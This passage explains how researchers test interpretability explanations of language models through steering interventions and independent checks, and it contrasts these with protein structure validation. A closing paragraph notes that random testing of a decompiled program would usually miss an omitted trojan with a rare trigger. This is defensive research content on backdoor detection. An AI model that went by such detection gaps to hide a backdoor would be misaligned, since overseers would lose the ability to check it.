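The number α sets the strength of the push. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. In another experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation made the model less likely to give the answer that its instructions said would be rewarded. Random pushes had less effect, which is good evidence that the explanation identified something the model was using.

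Researchers can also test an explanation by intervening on the model without using any part of the explainer. Llama-3.1-8B often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. When the concept decoder was asked what the model was considering, its answers mentioned times and dates around 30 per cent of the time, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90 per cent of cases. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates. This is a stronger check than steering with the explainer's own reconstructor because it did not depend on the decoder.

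Checking a predicted protein structure is more thorough than testing an explanation by intervention. An experiment measures the positions of nearly all the atoms independently of the prediction, so comparing the two shows where the prediction is wrong and by how much. An intervention tests one consequence of one claim. If the model's behaviour changes as expected, the claim about "rabbit" gains support, but the other sentences in the explanation do not. If nothing changes, the explanation could still be right, because the intervention may have been too weak or applied at the wrong layer.

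An advantage of interventions is that researchers can repeat them on the exact network they want to explain, as often as their computing resources allow. They can also check a decompiler's program by running it alongside the network, but this check covers only the inputs they try. If the program and the network disagree on one input in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that a test on 1,000 random inputs will find no disagreement. If the program leaves out a trojan whose trigger appears in one input in a million, the same test will miss the omission 99.9 per cent of the time.
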